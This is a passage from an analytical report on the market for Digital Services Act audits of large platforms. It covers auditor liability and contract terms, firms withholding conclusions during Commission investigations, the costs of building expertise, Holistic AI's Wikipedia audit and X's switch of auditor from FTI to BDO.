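A firm that meets the independence rules may still not want to audit a platform, because its opinion could turn out to be wrong. Suppose an auditor concludes that a video site's measures to protect children comply with the DSA, and a year later the European Commission fines the site over those measures. The site might blame the auditor for not warning it. Investors who lost money when the share price fell and parents whose children saw harmful videos might blame the auditor too. A professional regulator could also ask how the auditor reached its conclusion.

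The DSA leaves most of these risks to contracts and national law. EY's published contract with Google shows how far a large firm can reduce them.

### Who could take action against an auditor

The Digital Services Act neither caps auditors' liability nor creates a special right to sue them. Its exemption from liability protects providers of online services, mainly against claims over what their users post. Article 54 lets users seek compensation from a provider that breaks its duties but does not mention the provider's auditor. The Delegated Regulation does not list liability among the terms the audit contract must contain. By contrast, the European Commission recommended in 2008 that member states limit auditors' liability for audits of company accounts.

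The DSA exposes auditors to one penalty. During an investigation, the Commission can request information from them and fine them up to 1% of their annual income or worldwide turnover for an incorrect or misleading answer. This penalty does not apply to errors in the audit itself.

A platform could sue its auditor for breach of contract if the auditor did not take the care it had promised. The platform would also have to show that a more careful audit would have prevented its loss. This could be difficult, because the platform runs the service and may have known more about its own breach of the rules than the auditor did.

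Investors and users have no contract with the auditor, so they would usually have to claim negligence or its equivalent in national law. New York courts accept few such claims against accountants. Under *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), an outsider must generally show that the accountants knew this particular party would rely on their work for a particular purpose, and that the accountants' conduct showed this knowledge. A European user would normally sue under the law of the country where the harm occurred, and these laws differ. Someone who never read the audit report would probably find it hard to prove that it caused their loss.

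Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can also sue an expert over a misleading statement in an offering document if the expert consented to be named there as its source. An audit firm can avoid this risk by withholding consent.

A professional regulator can penalize an auditor without showing that anyone lost money. The UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in late 2025 for faking audit evidence, though Albert notes that the case had nothing to do with X or the DSA. EY audited Google under American and international accounting standards, so a careless audit could lead to professional discipline. FTI, a consultancy, instead followed guidelines from ISACA, an association for information-systems auditors, and probably has less to fear from accounting regulators.

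### EY's contract with Google

On 20 February 2024, EY and Google signed one contract for all five Google services, with fees of up to $12 million plus expenses. The contract, including its terms on liability, is annexed to Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024).

| Subject | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Maximum damages | The fees Google paid in the 12 months before the event that caused the loss |
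| Indirect losses | Neither side can claim lost profits, data or goodwill |
| Deadline | Google must claim within a year of learning the facts and within two years of the end of the work |
| Whom Google can sue | Only the American partnership that signed, not other EY firms or individual staff |
| Claims by outsiders | Google covers EY's losses and legal costs if the claim arises from disclosure of the report |
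| Damage from EY's tests | Google bears the cost unless EY acted with wilful misconduct |
| Disputes | New York law, with mediation followed by confidential arbitration |

The cap, the deadline and the exclusion of indirect losses apply if EY makes an ordinary mistake, which is the more likely problem, but not if it commits fraud or wilful misconduct.

Google could therefore recover at most about $12 million for such a mistake. AliExpress's €550 million fine was around 50 times as much. The actual limit could be well below $12 million, because it depends on what Google had already paid. EY billed monthly and Google had 45 days to pay, so a mistake in spring 2024 might have come after only one or two payments.

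The deadline is also short compared with the Commission's investigations. EY signed its report on YouTube on 27 September 2024. If the work ended then, Google had until September 2026 to bring a claim. The Commission took two years from opening its case against X to issuing its first fine, so a decision about a platform's conduct in the first audit year could easily come too late for a claim.

The contract also limits who may rely on the report. EY intended it only for Google, the Commission and the national Digital Services Coordinator. The DSA requires Google to publish the report, but EY states in it that YouTube users should not rely on it. Google may not quote the report in documents for selling securities or in periodic reports to investors without EY's written consent, which should help protect EY from claims under US securities law.

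Such wording cannot stop a platform from advertising its results. Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of its audit conclusions showed full compliance and that none was "adverse". The DSA has no "adverse" category. Accountants use the term when a company fails as a whole, and call an opinion "qualified" when the company complies with some exceptions. EY's overall opinion on YouTube was "qualified" but still "negative". According to Compact, every 2024 report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, so readers could easily have taken Meta's statement to mean more than it did.

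EY also limited what it promised to do. It would not interpret the law for Google, and it did not guarantee that its report would satisfy the DSA. EY and Google could agree to leave out any obligation that turned out to be outside EY's experience, which is hard to reconcile with the legal duty to audit all of Chapter III. Google also had to state in writing that it complied, and EY would have had to withdraw if Google refused. EY was therefore examining a claim that Google had already made.

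Holznagel quotes the same exclusion of legal interpretation from EY's agreement with Meta. FTI protected itself differently in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), stating that its findings did not prejudge any proceedings by the Commission. It also described reasonable assurance as comfort that falls short of a guarantee but is adequate for the likely benefits, which is looser than the legal definition.

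Deloitte and KPMG may have negotiated different terms from EY's. Platforms must annex these contracts to the audit reports, so a new bidder can read EY's terms and ask for the same. The bidder might not get them, because Google may have given EY, its long-standing financial auditor, terms it would refuse an unfamiliar firm.

### Vague duties and the 2023 consultation

An auditor of company accounts can compare the figures with detailed accounting standards. A DSA auditor must assess whether a platform's measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how the platform dealt with each risk before and after introducing the measures. When the first audits began, no agreed benchmark existed for how effective a measure had to be.

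Suppose a platform's warning labels reduce the sharing of false election claims by 20%. An auditor can gather enough evidence to be confident in that figure, but it must then decide whether 20% is enough to comply with the law. If it decides that it is, and the Commission later decides that the platform should have achieved 50%, the auditor's conclusion will look wrong even though its facts were right. More testing would have made the figure more reliable but done little to help the auditor predict how the Commission would interpret the law.

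Auditors can disagree about narrower duties too. Article 26(2) requires platforms to let users declare that their posts contain advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that auditors interpreted this duty differently, although all the platforms passed.

Audit firms and platforms raised these problems before the first audits. The European Commission published its draft rules on 5 May 2023 and received 44 replies by the close of the consultation on 2 June. Liability may help explain why large audit firms asked to apply existing standards. A firm that follows an established standard can more easily defend its conclusion by showing that it used accepted procedures, even if the Commission later disagrees with the result.

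Mazars asked for the audits to follow ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than historical accounts. It wanted the Commission or an independent body to set the audit criteria, with auditors using each platform's own criteria until then. It also proposed limited assurance for the audits due in 2024 and reasonable assurance only from 2025, so support for reasonable assurance was not quite as unanimous as the Commission had reported.

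The platforms' trade body, CCIA Europe, went further in its *Feedback on the Digital Services Act’s Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023), warning that requiring reasonable assurance on vague duties "might be a deterrent for auditing organisations". It suggested starting with duties that can be checked with a yes-or-no answer and leaving out those still too unclear to audit. Under this proposal, auditors would not have had to judge whether measures were "reasonable, proportionate and effective" until there was a standard for doing so.

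CCIA Europe's warning is weak evidence that liability kept firms away, because its members stood to gain from easier audits and it was predicting how other companies would behave. It also warned that auditors might instead become so cautious that a positive conclusion would be "close to impossible", but Compact reports that 72% of conclusions in the first round were positive and another 17% were positive with comments. It is harder to check whether the standard deterred any firms. All 19 services found an auditor, but this doesn't show how many firms they had to ask.

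Not everyone wanted the Commission to solve the problem with more benchmarks. *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, from the German think tank SNV, criticised the use of benchmarks and metrics to rate the probability and severity of risks. The Centre for Competition Policy at the University of East Anglia worried that a few audit firms would end up setting the standards, and could set them low.

The Commission's final rules still require reasonable assurance from the first year, a separate conclusion for every obligation, and an assessment of whether measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Some platforms had asked for an audit of their compliance at a single point in time, but the rules require one that covers a whole period. Mazars had wanted ISAE 3000 to be compulsory, but the Commission left it optional, and EY used it.

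Two other provisions make the work less risky. Auditors can use the platform's benchmarks instead of inventing their own, and Article 8(8) of the Delegated Regulation allows audits to have gaps.

Auditors also have more guidance now than in 2024. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Compact suggests that platforms could use them as benchmarks and explain any departures. The guidelines are not binding, so an auditor that follows them could still be wrong, but it would have a better defence.

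### Withholding conclusions during investigations

Large audit firms have also reduced their risk by not giving an opinion where the Commission might soon contradict them. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit networks. According to Albert, the group advised auditors in a position paper that, in many cases, they should not issue a conclusion on an obligation if the Commission is already investigating the platform over it.

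In the 2024 round, auditors issued disclaimers of opinion on the systemic-risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 for four services under investigation: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They often reached no conclusion on other provisions too. Holznagel lists 14 provisions on which EY reached no conclusion for Facebook, including some on handling complaints and protecting minors, and six on which KPMG reached none for TikTok. BDO followed the group's advice when it audited X in 2025, although FTI, the auditor the year before, had not.

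EY said it could not be confident enough to give an opinion because the Commission's investigation might produce significant evidence against Facebook that EY had not seen. It also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully.

Albert infers that the real reason for EY's disclaimers at Facebook was fear of liability, because an auditor that gives a clear opinion could face a professional or legal challenge if the Commission later disagrees. EY's other audits are consistent with this. It reached conclusions on Article 34 for Google Search, where the duty was just as vague, so vagueness alone cannot explain the Facebook disclaimers. But missing evidence could also explain the difference, since it too would be a problem only where the Commission was investigating.

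If EY's terms with Meta resemble its terms with Google, a large claim by Meta was probably not EY's main worry. A contract can limit what the client recovers, but it can't stop a professional regulator from acting or other clients from losing confidence in the firm. If a firm withheld a conclusion only because it lacked evidence, it should be willing to reach one once the Commission closes the case and publishes its findings. If it still waited until the platform's appeals were over, fear of being contradicted would be a better explanation.

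Holznagel argues that these gaps are unlawful, because Article 37 requires an audit of every applicable obligation and makes no exception for obligations under investigation. Confidentiality might justify removing passages from the public report, but not skipping the audit. A platform's refusal to cooperate might be a better excuse, but EY reported no refusal. Holznagel also doubts that a platform's right not to incriminate itself could justify the gaps, and the auditors did not invoke that right. He adds that independent scrutiny matters most for the obligations the Commission is investigating.

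The firms' best reply is Article 8(8), which lets an auditor withhold a conclusion if it explains why it could not reach reasonable assurance. Article 37(5) of the DSA similarly requires an auditor to explain why it could not audit something or express an opinion. Neither provision limits the acceptable reasons to a lack of cooperation. An auditor that knows the Commission may hold important evidence could honestly decide that its own evidence is not enough.

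This reply rebuts the claim that the law never permits an auditor to omit a conclusion, but it is a much weaker defence of doing so as a general policy. Article 8(8) requires reasons for each missing conclusion, and an open investigation does not make every conclusion equally uncertain. Evidence of a breach that the auditor has not seen could undermine a positive conclusion but would hardly undermine a negative one. An auditor that has already found clear evidence of a breach could therefore report it without waiting for the Commission. According to Albert, the Commission has not formally addressed the practice of omitting conclusions.

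Platforms have little reason to object, because a missing conclusion, unlike a negative one, does not make the overall opinion negative.

### When the risk is worth taking

A simple rule shows how these protections could affect a firm's decision. The firm should accept an audit if its profit margin is greater than the probability of a claim multiplied by the loss if one occurs:

margin > probability × loss

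Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm would make a profit of €0.6 million on an audit with a €3 million fee. It thinks there is a 2% chance of a serious dispute that would cost it €50 million (€40 million in damages paid to the platform and €10 million in other costs, such as regulatory penalties and lost business). The expected loss of €1 million exceeds the profit, so the firm should decline.

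Now suppose the contract caps the damages the firm could owe the platform at the €3 million fee. The cap doesn't affect the other €10 million, so the possible loss falls to €13 million and the expected loss to €0.26 million, which means the firm should accept.

The firm could instead withhold conclusions on the obligations that the Commission is investigating. If most of the risk came from those obligations, this might reduce the chance of a dispute from 2% to 0.5%.

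| Protection (invented numbers) | Chance of a dispute | Possible loss | Expected loss | Accept for €0.6 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | €50 million | €1 million | No |
| Cap on damages | 2% | €13 million | €0.26 million | Yes |
| Disclaimers | 0.5% | €50 million | €0.25 million | Yes |
| Both | 0.5% | €13 million | €0.065 million | Yes |

A real firm would not know the probability so precisely, because DSA audits are too new to have much of a record. If it thought the chance was between 0.5% and 4%, its expected loss without protection would be between €0.25 million and €2 million, and it could not tell whether to accept the audit. With the cap, the expected loss would be at most €0.52 million, so it could accept without a better estimate.

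The rule also holds only if the firm could survive the loss. A global network could probably pay €50 million, but a claim of that size might bankrupt a small specialist. Such a firm might decline even a profitable audit, or buy insurance and charge a higher fee to cover the premium. It therefore needs a cap more than EY does. If platforms offered smaller firms the terms that Google gave EY, the risk of being sued by the client would probably keep few of them out of the market.

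## Technical expertise and the cost of entry

Good contract terms can protect a small firm from a large claim, but the firm still needs staff who can do the audit. They have to gather evidence as accountants do, test algorithms, judge content and assess risks to children. Few firms already do all of this, and a newcomer has to hire or train staff before it knows how many platforms will become clients.

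### The skills one audit needs

Under recital 9 of the European Commission's audit rules, a platform should check that its auditor understands risk management, including the risks to society listed in the DSA. The auditor should also understand the service being audited, for example how its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees) work and affect people. In practice, an audit of a social network needs at least six skills.

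| Skill | What an auditor might use it for |
|---|---|
| Assurance methods | Choosing a sample of moderation decisions and deciding whether it is enough evidence |
| Law | Deciding whether a post counts as advertising under the DSA |
| Recommender and advertising systems | Testing whether a feed changes when a user turns off personalisation |
| Content moderation | Judging whether moderators were right to leave a post online |
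| Fundamental rights | Checking whether a filter for terrorist content also removes news reports |
| Child safety | Finding out whether children can get around an age check |

Assessing a single post can require several of these skills. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that reads "yes, let's do that", which looks harmless until the auditor sees that it answers an antisemitic post. It also describes a TikTok video with German text in the background, a French-speaking creator and English hashtags. To check how a platform moderates such content, an auditor needs people who know the languages and politics of the countries concerned as well as their laws.

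On child safety, the European Commission expects the auditor to understand how minors use the service, find out whether its age checks work, and assess whether the platform can detect people who try to harm children. On fundamental rights, Zornetta would ideally want auditors who can do human rights impact assessments, which are structured studies of how a company's activities affect people's rights.

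### What accounting firms and specialists lack

Large accounting firms have the assurance methods and the staff, but they are less likely to employ people who have run a moderation team or studied how children use social media. They do have technologists, and Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) report in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that by early 2024 all four of the largest firms were advertising services for responsible or trustworthy AI. These services mostly help companies manage their own AI systems, so they are only weak evidence that the firms could test a social network's feed.

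A firm that specialises in algorithms may be able to test a platform's feed but lack the expertise for the rest of the audit. Chapter III of the DSA also covers complaint handling, checks on traders, public reporting and the platform's compliance department. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) argues for much more testing of algorithms in DSA audits, but accepts that such tests can't assess a platform's organisation, security or written policies.

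A specialist firm also has to work quickly. A platform's first audit can take at most a year, so a firm with ten employees can't make up for its size by taking three years. Terzis and colleagues warned that auditors might face more evidence than they could review in time. Before the audit, the platform is supposed to confirm that its auditor can obtain any missing skills in time, which is easier to show for a firm that already has the staff.

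Accounting firms also already pay for insurance, written audit procedures and internal reviews of the work before anyone signs the opinion, while a specialist might have to buy or build these. Where a firm has its offices seems to matter less, since FTI Consulting and BDO both audited X from London.

### How many audits pay for the investment

Before the European Commission finished its rules, Broughton Micova and Calef, two researchers at the University of East Anglia, warned in *Feedback on draft EU Delegated Regulation Ares (2023) 3171302* (2023) that acquiring these skills would involve significant "fixed costs", meaning costs that stay the same however many clients a firm has. They expected these costs to limit both the number and the variety of auditors, and thought new firms were unlikely to enter the market soon.

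They gave no figures, but the logic is easy to work through. A firm breaks even when the profit from its audits has paid back what it invested:

audits needed = investment ÷ (fee − cost of performing one audit)

Suppose a platform pays €2.5 million for an audit that costs €2 million to perform, leaving the auditor €0.5 million. These numbers are invented, but the fee is realistic for a large platform. EY's contract with Google allowed fees of up to $12 million for five services, an average of $2.4 million each. The investment needed to enter the market depends on what the firm already has.

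| Type of firm (invented numbers) | Investment | Audits needed | Clients needed to break even in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firm that needs technical staff | €1.5 million | 3 | 1 |
| Algorithm specialist that needs assurance staff and procedures | €3 million | 6 | 2 |
| Firm that needs both | €6 million | 12 | 4 |

With 28 designated services, four clients would be 14% of the market. That share would be hard to win because most platforms keep their auditor from year to year. Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT all need their first audit in 2027. If the firm that needs both kinds of staff won only those three, it would take four years to break even. A large accounting firm that won Google's five services would break even in its first year.

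The result is also very sensitive to the fee. If competition cut the fee by 10%, to €2.25 million, the profit on each audit would halve and every firm in the table would need twice as many audits. A slightly lower fee might therefore reduce the number of auditors that a market this small can support from several to only a few.

This simple model leaves out two opposing effects. A firm can use the same staff for other work, such as assessments under the EU's AI Act, which Terzis and colleagues expected both start-ups and large firms to pursue. The DSA audits then don't have to pay back the whole investment. But some of the investment is useful for only one platform. Solarova and colleagues note that researchers who test algorithms with automated accounts have to write separate software for each platform. A firm that has built such tools for TikTok can audit TikTok more cheaply the next year,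 but a rival would have to build its own.

The prediction has partly held up. A few firms outside the Big Four did enter, but FTI and BDO were already large professional firms, and Holistic AI is the only small specialist known to have led an audit. Fixed costs are a plausible reason for the lack of small specialists, but a poor explanation for the absence of PwC, which already had about as much of the necessary staff and procedures as EY, Deloitte and KPMG.

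### Sharing an audit

An audit firm does not need every skill itself, because Recital 3 of the Delegated Regulation lets a platform hire several firms or a consortium, and a firm can also subcontract work it can't do. The European Commission gives algorithms, fundamental rights and illegal content as examples of subjects that may need other experts. The Commission wanted to "pre-empt unintended consequences in the market for auditing services", but it did not explain what those might be.

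A video platform could, for instance, hire an accounting firm for most of the audit, a university laboratory for the recommender system and a children's rights organisation for the protection of minors. Each would have to meet the independence rules on its own, but they could pool their expertise. The audit report would have to state who was responsible for each part, and the platform would have to make sure that the auditors together covered every obligation.

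Broughton Micova and Calef proposed that the rules allow, or even encourage, platforms to use different auditors for different kinds of risk, so that consortia and non-profit organisations could enter the market. The final rules allow this but give platforms no particular reason to do it. A platform that hires three auditors has to negotiate with each one and check it for conflicts of interest.

Sharing an audit would reduce the money a specialist has to risk, though not necessarily the number of clients it needs. Suppose the specialist invests €0.6 million and tests only the algorithms, charging €0.5 million per audit and spending €0.4 million. It would still need six audits to break even, the same number as if it did whole audits, but it would lose only a fifth as much if no clients came.

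Platforms don't seem to have used consortia in the first round, since Sekwenz and colleagues list a single auditor for every service they examined. Those auditors may still have used subcontractors. The European Commission's template requires auditors to name every organisation involved, along with each team member's employer and tasks, and has a separate section for outside parties the auditor only consulted. A reader of all the reports could therefore count the specialists who took part, unless the platforms had removed their names from the public versions.

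Even if specialists get this work, Terzis and colleagues doubt that it would make them a real alternative to the accounting firms. They describe three possible futures: the Big Four might buy up the specialists, start-ups might win much of the market but depend on investors, or universities and non-profits might develop the leading methods. They see subcontracting as a link between all three, because it lets a large firm use a specialist's knowledge while keeping control of the audit. As an early sign of such ties, they cite Deloitte's partnership with an AI start-up, Chatterbox Labs, to improve its AI products.

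Their main concern is that a specialist subcontractor that relies on EY for future work may hesitate to write a harsh assessment when it finds something wrong. EY, as lead auditor, also decides how much of that assessment to put in the final report. The platform is meant to check the subcontractor's independence but will get much of its information from EY. Financial auditors similarly often struggle to supervise the other firms they use to audit a client's foreign subsidiaries. Supervision would be harder still if the lead firm did not understand the tests its subcontractor was running.

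Terzis and colleagues wrote before the first audit reports came out, so this was a forecast. The published accounts of those reports don't identify any specialist working under an accounting firm, so the large firms may have relied on their own staff, in which case the quality of the technical work depended on the skills of those staff.

### Whether the large firms had the expertise

Zornetta questions whether accounting firms knew enough about content moderation and platform governance to evaluate them properly. The most detailed evidence comes from Solarova and colleagues, who compared four reports from the 2024 round: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. Two of the researchers read each report independently, then recorded how the auditor had checked three duties, what evidence it cited and what it concluded.

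| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users choose how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that users could easily find and change the settings | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes made during the year |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported checking how YouTube sorts adults from minors, but gave no accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
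| Do not target ads using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that contracts made the advertiser's side responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

The checks on sensitive data could all miss indirect targeting. An advertiser that can't select "people with diabetes" might still reach many of them by choosing people who watch videos about insulin pumps. To find out whether this happens, an auditor would have to examine who sees the ads.

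Solarova and colleagues conclude that the methods were inconsistent and often lacked technical depth. They also noticed that KPMG reached negative conclusions where it admitted its evidence was limited, while EY reached positive ones on similarly difficult questions. If KPMG's only problem was missing evidence, it should have issued a disclaimer instead.

The comparison covers only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done tests that those versions don't describe. The paper presents its sample as all the first-round reports on major social media platforms, but it leaves out X, Snapchat, Pinterest and LinkedIn. It therefore includes no audit by Deloitte or by a firm outside the Big Four, and can't show whether a specialist firm would have done better.

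At YouTube, EY changed the settings and compared the results, so it evidently knew how to do this kind of test. At Facebook, it described only a check that the settings were available. That is close to what the law literally requires, but a platform could pass that check with a button that did nothing. The weaker check doesn't show that EY lacked the necessary skills. EY may have thought that the law did not require more, or that the extra test wasn't worth its cost. The Delegated Regulation largely leaves that choice to the auditor.

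The accounting firms' sampling methods are easier to assess. Sekwenz and colleagues found from EY's reports that it typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from. It tested at least 15 more if it found a mistake. If a platform mishandled 5% of user complaints, a random sample of 25 would contain no mistakes about 28% of the time, and EY would miss the problem if it relied on that sample alone. Such sampling may be good enough to check that a routine procedure generally works, but auditors can learn little from it about an algorithm that treats users differently and changes during the year.

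KPMG took larger samples where it saw more risk, while Deloitte sometimes used statistical methods and sometimes its own judgement. Both explained their choices in less detail than EY. Even EY acknowledged limits to its assessment of algorithms in its report on Pinterest.

An auditor that lacks the skills to answer a difficult question can also leave it out. Terzis and colleagues predicted that auditors would use Article 37(5) of the DSA to avoid complicated social questions. Most of the well-known omissions in the first round were instead due to the Commission's investigations. But according to KPMG, Zalando was among the three services with the highest share of missing conclusions in the second round, and its auditor, Deloitte, blamed insufficient evidence.

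It is hard to tell whether technical work improved in that round, partly because only some reports set out the testing method for every obligation. KPMG found no negative conclusions on recommender systems in 2025, but it also found that platforms still explained too little about how their algorithms weigh different factors. The lack of negative conclusions could mean that the platforms had improved or that the auditors had simply accepted more.

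Solarova and colleagues suggest a more demanding test for ads shown to minors. The auditor would create two groups of automated accounts with the same interests, one posing as users aged 14 to 17 and the other as users aged 18 to 25. Each account would first watch videos on a subject such as gaming, then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days while the auditor counted the ads that matched its interests. If the younger accounts did not receive significantly fewer of these ads, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

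That last step is a mistake because, with too few accounts, even a large difference between the groups might not be statistically significant, and the auditor would accuse a platform that had followed the law. Comparing younger accounts with each other would be better. If accounts with a history of gaming videos got more gaming ads than accounts with a history of beauty videos, while both were watching the same things, the platform would probably be using their histories to choose ads.

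Testing a platform with automated accounts is still useful, because it measures what the platform does instead of what its documents describe. But the researchers acknowledge that automated accounts don't behave much like real people and that other teams often can't reproduce the results. An audit firm would have to solve these problems before it could base a reasonable-assurance opinion on such tests, which adds to the cost of entering the market.

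### Holistic AI's audit of Wikipedia

Holistic AI is the best available example of what a specialist can do by itself. The company advertises combined expertise in law, policy, machine learning and AI ethics on its sales page, *Independent Audit under the Digital Services Act*. It completed its first audit of Wikipedia on 16 December 2024, according to its *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act*. Holistic AI now uses the audit as a case study to attract other clients, so the work may have been worth taking even if the fee did not cover the initial investment.

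Wikipedia was the only service in the 2024 round with no negative conclusions. Its volunteer-run newspaper, the *Signpost*, covered the audit and reported one minor shortcoming, which concerned providing the terms of use in all the EU's official languages (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024, *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"*).

Wikipedia is an unusual client, however, because commercial algorithms matter less there than on any other very large platform. Its auditor, Holistic AI, is known for its work on algorithms. The firm pointed out that the site has no ads, marketplace or ratings. It therefore had no advertising system to test for the profiling of minors and no traders whose identities it had to check.

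Other parts of the audit were probably harder than usual. Volunteers write and moderate most of Wikipedia, but the DSA places its duties on the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. Planet Wikimedia's *How the Wikipedia model can help improve platform regulation* (2026) reports that researchers from the University of Amsterdam and the Catalan research centre Eurecat have asked the European Commission to clarify how responsibility is divided between the volunteers and the foundation. The researchers also worry that yearly audits could be too burdensome for a non-profit service with arguably low risks.

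Holistic AI's methods were not obviously more technical than those of the accounting firms. Sekwenz and colleagues classified Holistic AI's sampling as non-statistical and found no statistical data in its report. That may have been reasonable for Wikipedia, but an auditor of TikTok would need stronger evidence about what an algorithm shows to millions of different users.

According to KPMG, Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service in 2025, with Holistic AI still its auditor. KPMG's counting method may have exaggerated the change, because Holistic AI gave one conclusion for each article of the DSA and KPMG applied it to every obligation within that article. If Wikipedia failed one of six obligations in an article, KPMG would count six failures.

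The two audits show that a small specialist can examine a whole service and criticise its client, but they don't show that it could audit a large commercial platform. Reddit would be a good test because it relies on volunteer moderators, as Wikipedia does, but also sells advertising and recommends posts.

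## Public exposure and the risk of being replaced

Holistic AI uses its audit of Wikipedia to attract clients, but the same publicity could harm an auditor. A platform must publish its audit report, including the auditor's name. If the auditor was lenient and the European Commission later finds serious breaches, anyone can look up what the auditor missed. If the auditor was strict, the platform can hire a different firm the next year, and other platforms can read the report before choosing their own auditor.

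The audit of the pornography site Stripchat shows how leniency can backfire. According to KPMG, Stripchat was the only service with an entirely positive audit in 2025. The Commission then reached the preliminary view that Stripchat and three other pornography sites had failed to protect minors (SCL, *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach*, 2026). Stripchat's auditor has a reasonable defence, because the Commission judged the sites against guidelines it published only in July 2025, and its finding isn't final. But many people will notice only that the auditor passed a site that the Commission later faulted.

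Auditors can't keep their reports private, but they try to control how people use them. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025) forbids quoting it without BDO's written permission, except as the DSA's publication rules require. FTI Consulting left the documents proving its expertise out of its *Independent Audit* (2024) of X because they might have circulated without limit, but offered to share them confidentially on request.

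### EY's earlier work for X

X had lost an outside assessor before its first DSA audit. In 2022, when the company was still called Twitter, it settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and had to pay for independent assessments of its privacy and security programme. It hired EY that July. Elon Musk bought the company in October, and EY later resigned.

*Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) quotes the reasons that David Roque, the EY partner in charge, gave under oath. EY had planned to start work on site in January 2023, but X kept replying that it did not have the staff to help. In February X proposed 15 March, which EY thought left too little time. So many employees had left X that nobody was in charge of some privacy controls. EY also doubted that X would still have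 an executive who could vouch for the information it supplied.

Roque also described pressure from the regulator. He felt that even before EY had tested anything, FTC staff expected it to find deficiencies, and he said they gave EY a list of procedures to carry out. In his account, EY stood between "two competing parties" that each wanted a certain outcome. X cited this testimony when it asked the court for relief from the FTC's order. The court refused because it had no power to change the order, so it never decided whether the FTC had behaved improperly. By then the House Judiciary Committee (2023) had written to Roque personally to ask for information.

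EY's resignation is a documented case of a large audit firm quitting compliance work for one of these platforms. That work fell under American privacy law, and the resignation doesn't show that EY would have refused to audit X under the DSA. Still, any firm considering X's first DSA audit, which began in March 2024, could have read about what happened to EY.

### FTI's audit and the switch to BDO

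FTI had already reported on X's compliance with the same FTC order when it took that audit. In October 2023, X said the report had "vindicated" it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Says Outside Report Shows It Followed FTC Privacy Order* (2023). FTI later stated that it had staffed the DSA audit only with people who had not worked on any X matter for at least 12 months. But the DSA's 12-month rule applies to the whole firm, so that staffing would not have been enough to comply if the privacy work counted as a related non-audit service.

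FTI finished the audit in August 2024, while the Commission was investigating X over its systemic-risk duties. Albert notes that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on those duties. Under a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X left more borderline posts online but showed them to fewer people. X treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, and FTI criticized it for not also assessing the risks of leaving the posts up. FTI also found that X judged its safeguards only by how much forbidden content they had missed and users had then reported, so X couldn't confirm that the safeguards were reducing risk as intended.

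In other parts of the same report, FTI was more lenient than the Commission. As Scott (2024) points out in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*, FTI found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, although the Commission had accused X of the opposite in its preliminary findings. FTI also rated X's public archive of advertisements "positive with comments". It complained that the archive was hard to search but also suggested that X was keeping too much old data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X partly because the archive lacked essential data.

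X responded to FTI in September 2024 with its *Audit Implementation Report*. The company accepted many of the smaller recommendations, such as repairing its contact forms and publishing the accuracy of its moderation in each language. It declined the main recommendations on systemic risk and those on the advertising archive. Each time, it said it would wait for the Commission's decision, because the Commission was investigating these duties, their meaning was uncertain, and the decision might conflict with FTI's findings. The Commission later took a stricter view of the archive than FTI had.

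X also rejected some advice without citing an investigation. FTI had failed X on protecting minors because X generally accepted whatever age users gave. X replied that few minors use the service and that the age-checking standard FTI proposed would conflict with the DSA's limits on collecting personal data. It preferred to wait for the Commission's guidelines.

For its second audit, X hired BDO, which withheld conclusions on ten provisions under investigation. The table compares the two firms' conclusions on some of the main duties.

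| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Take all the required factors into account when assessing systemic risks | Negative | No conclusion |
| Reduce systemic risks | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep a public archive of advertisements | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
| Protect minors | Negative | Positive or positive with comments |
| Report on content moderation | Negative | Positive or positive with comments |
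| Report moderators' language skills and accuracy by language | Negative | Positive or positive with comments |

The first three rows follow the European Contact Group's advice, but the advice doesn't explain why BDO passed X on protecting minors after X had refused FTI's recommendations. X may have improved its age checks in the meantime, or BDO may have accepted a lower benchmark. On the two reporting duties, X had promised to correct the faults, so it may have deserved the better results.

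BDO still gave X an overall "negative" opinion, explaining that it would have been "positive with comments" without the ten missing conclusions. This is odd, because the rule BDO quotes requires at least one negative conclusion for an overall negative opinion, and BDO had reached none. X (2025) drew attention to BDO's remark that the opinion would otherwise have been better. BDO had made no recommendations to X.

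### What the switch says about X's motive

X gave no reason for changing auditor in its response to either audit. Albert describes BDO as a firm that X could expect to withhold its opinions, and asks whether audit capture has already happened under the DSA. The sequence fits his suspicion, because X had disagreed with FTI in writing and its next auditor came from a group with a known policy of not judging the disputed duties.

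But the order of events doesn't rule out a more ordinary explanation. BDO may have charged less, or FTI may not have wanted to continue. Albert notes that other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors from time to time. It would help to know whether X invited FTI to bid for the second audit.

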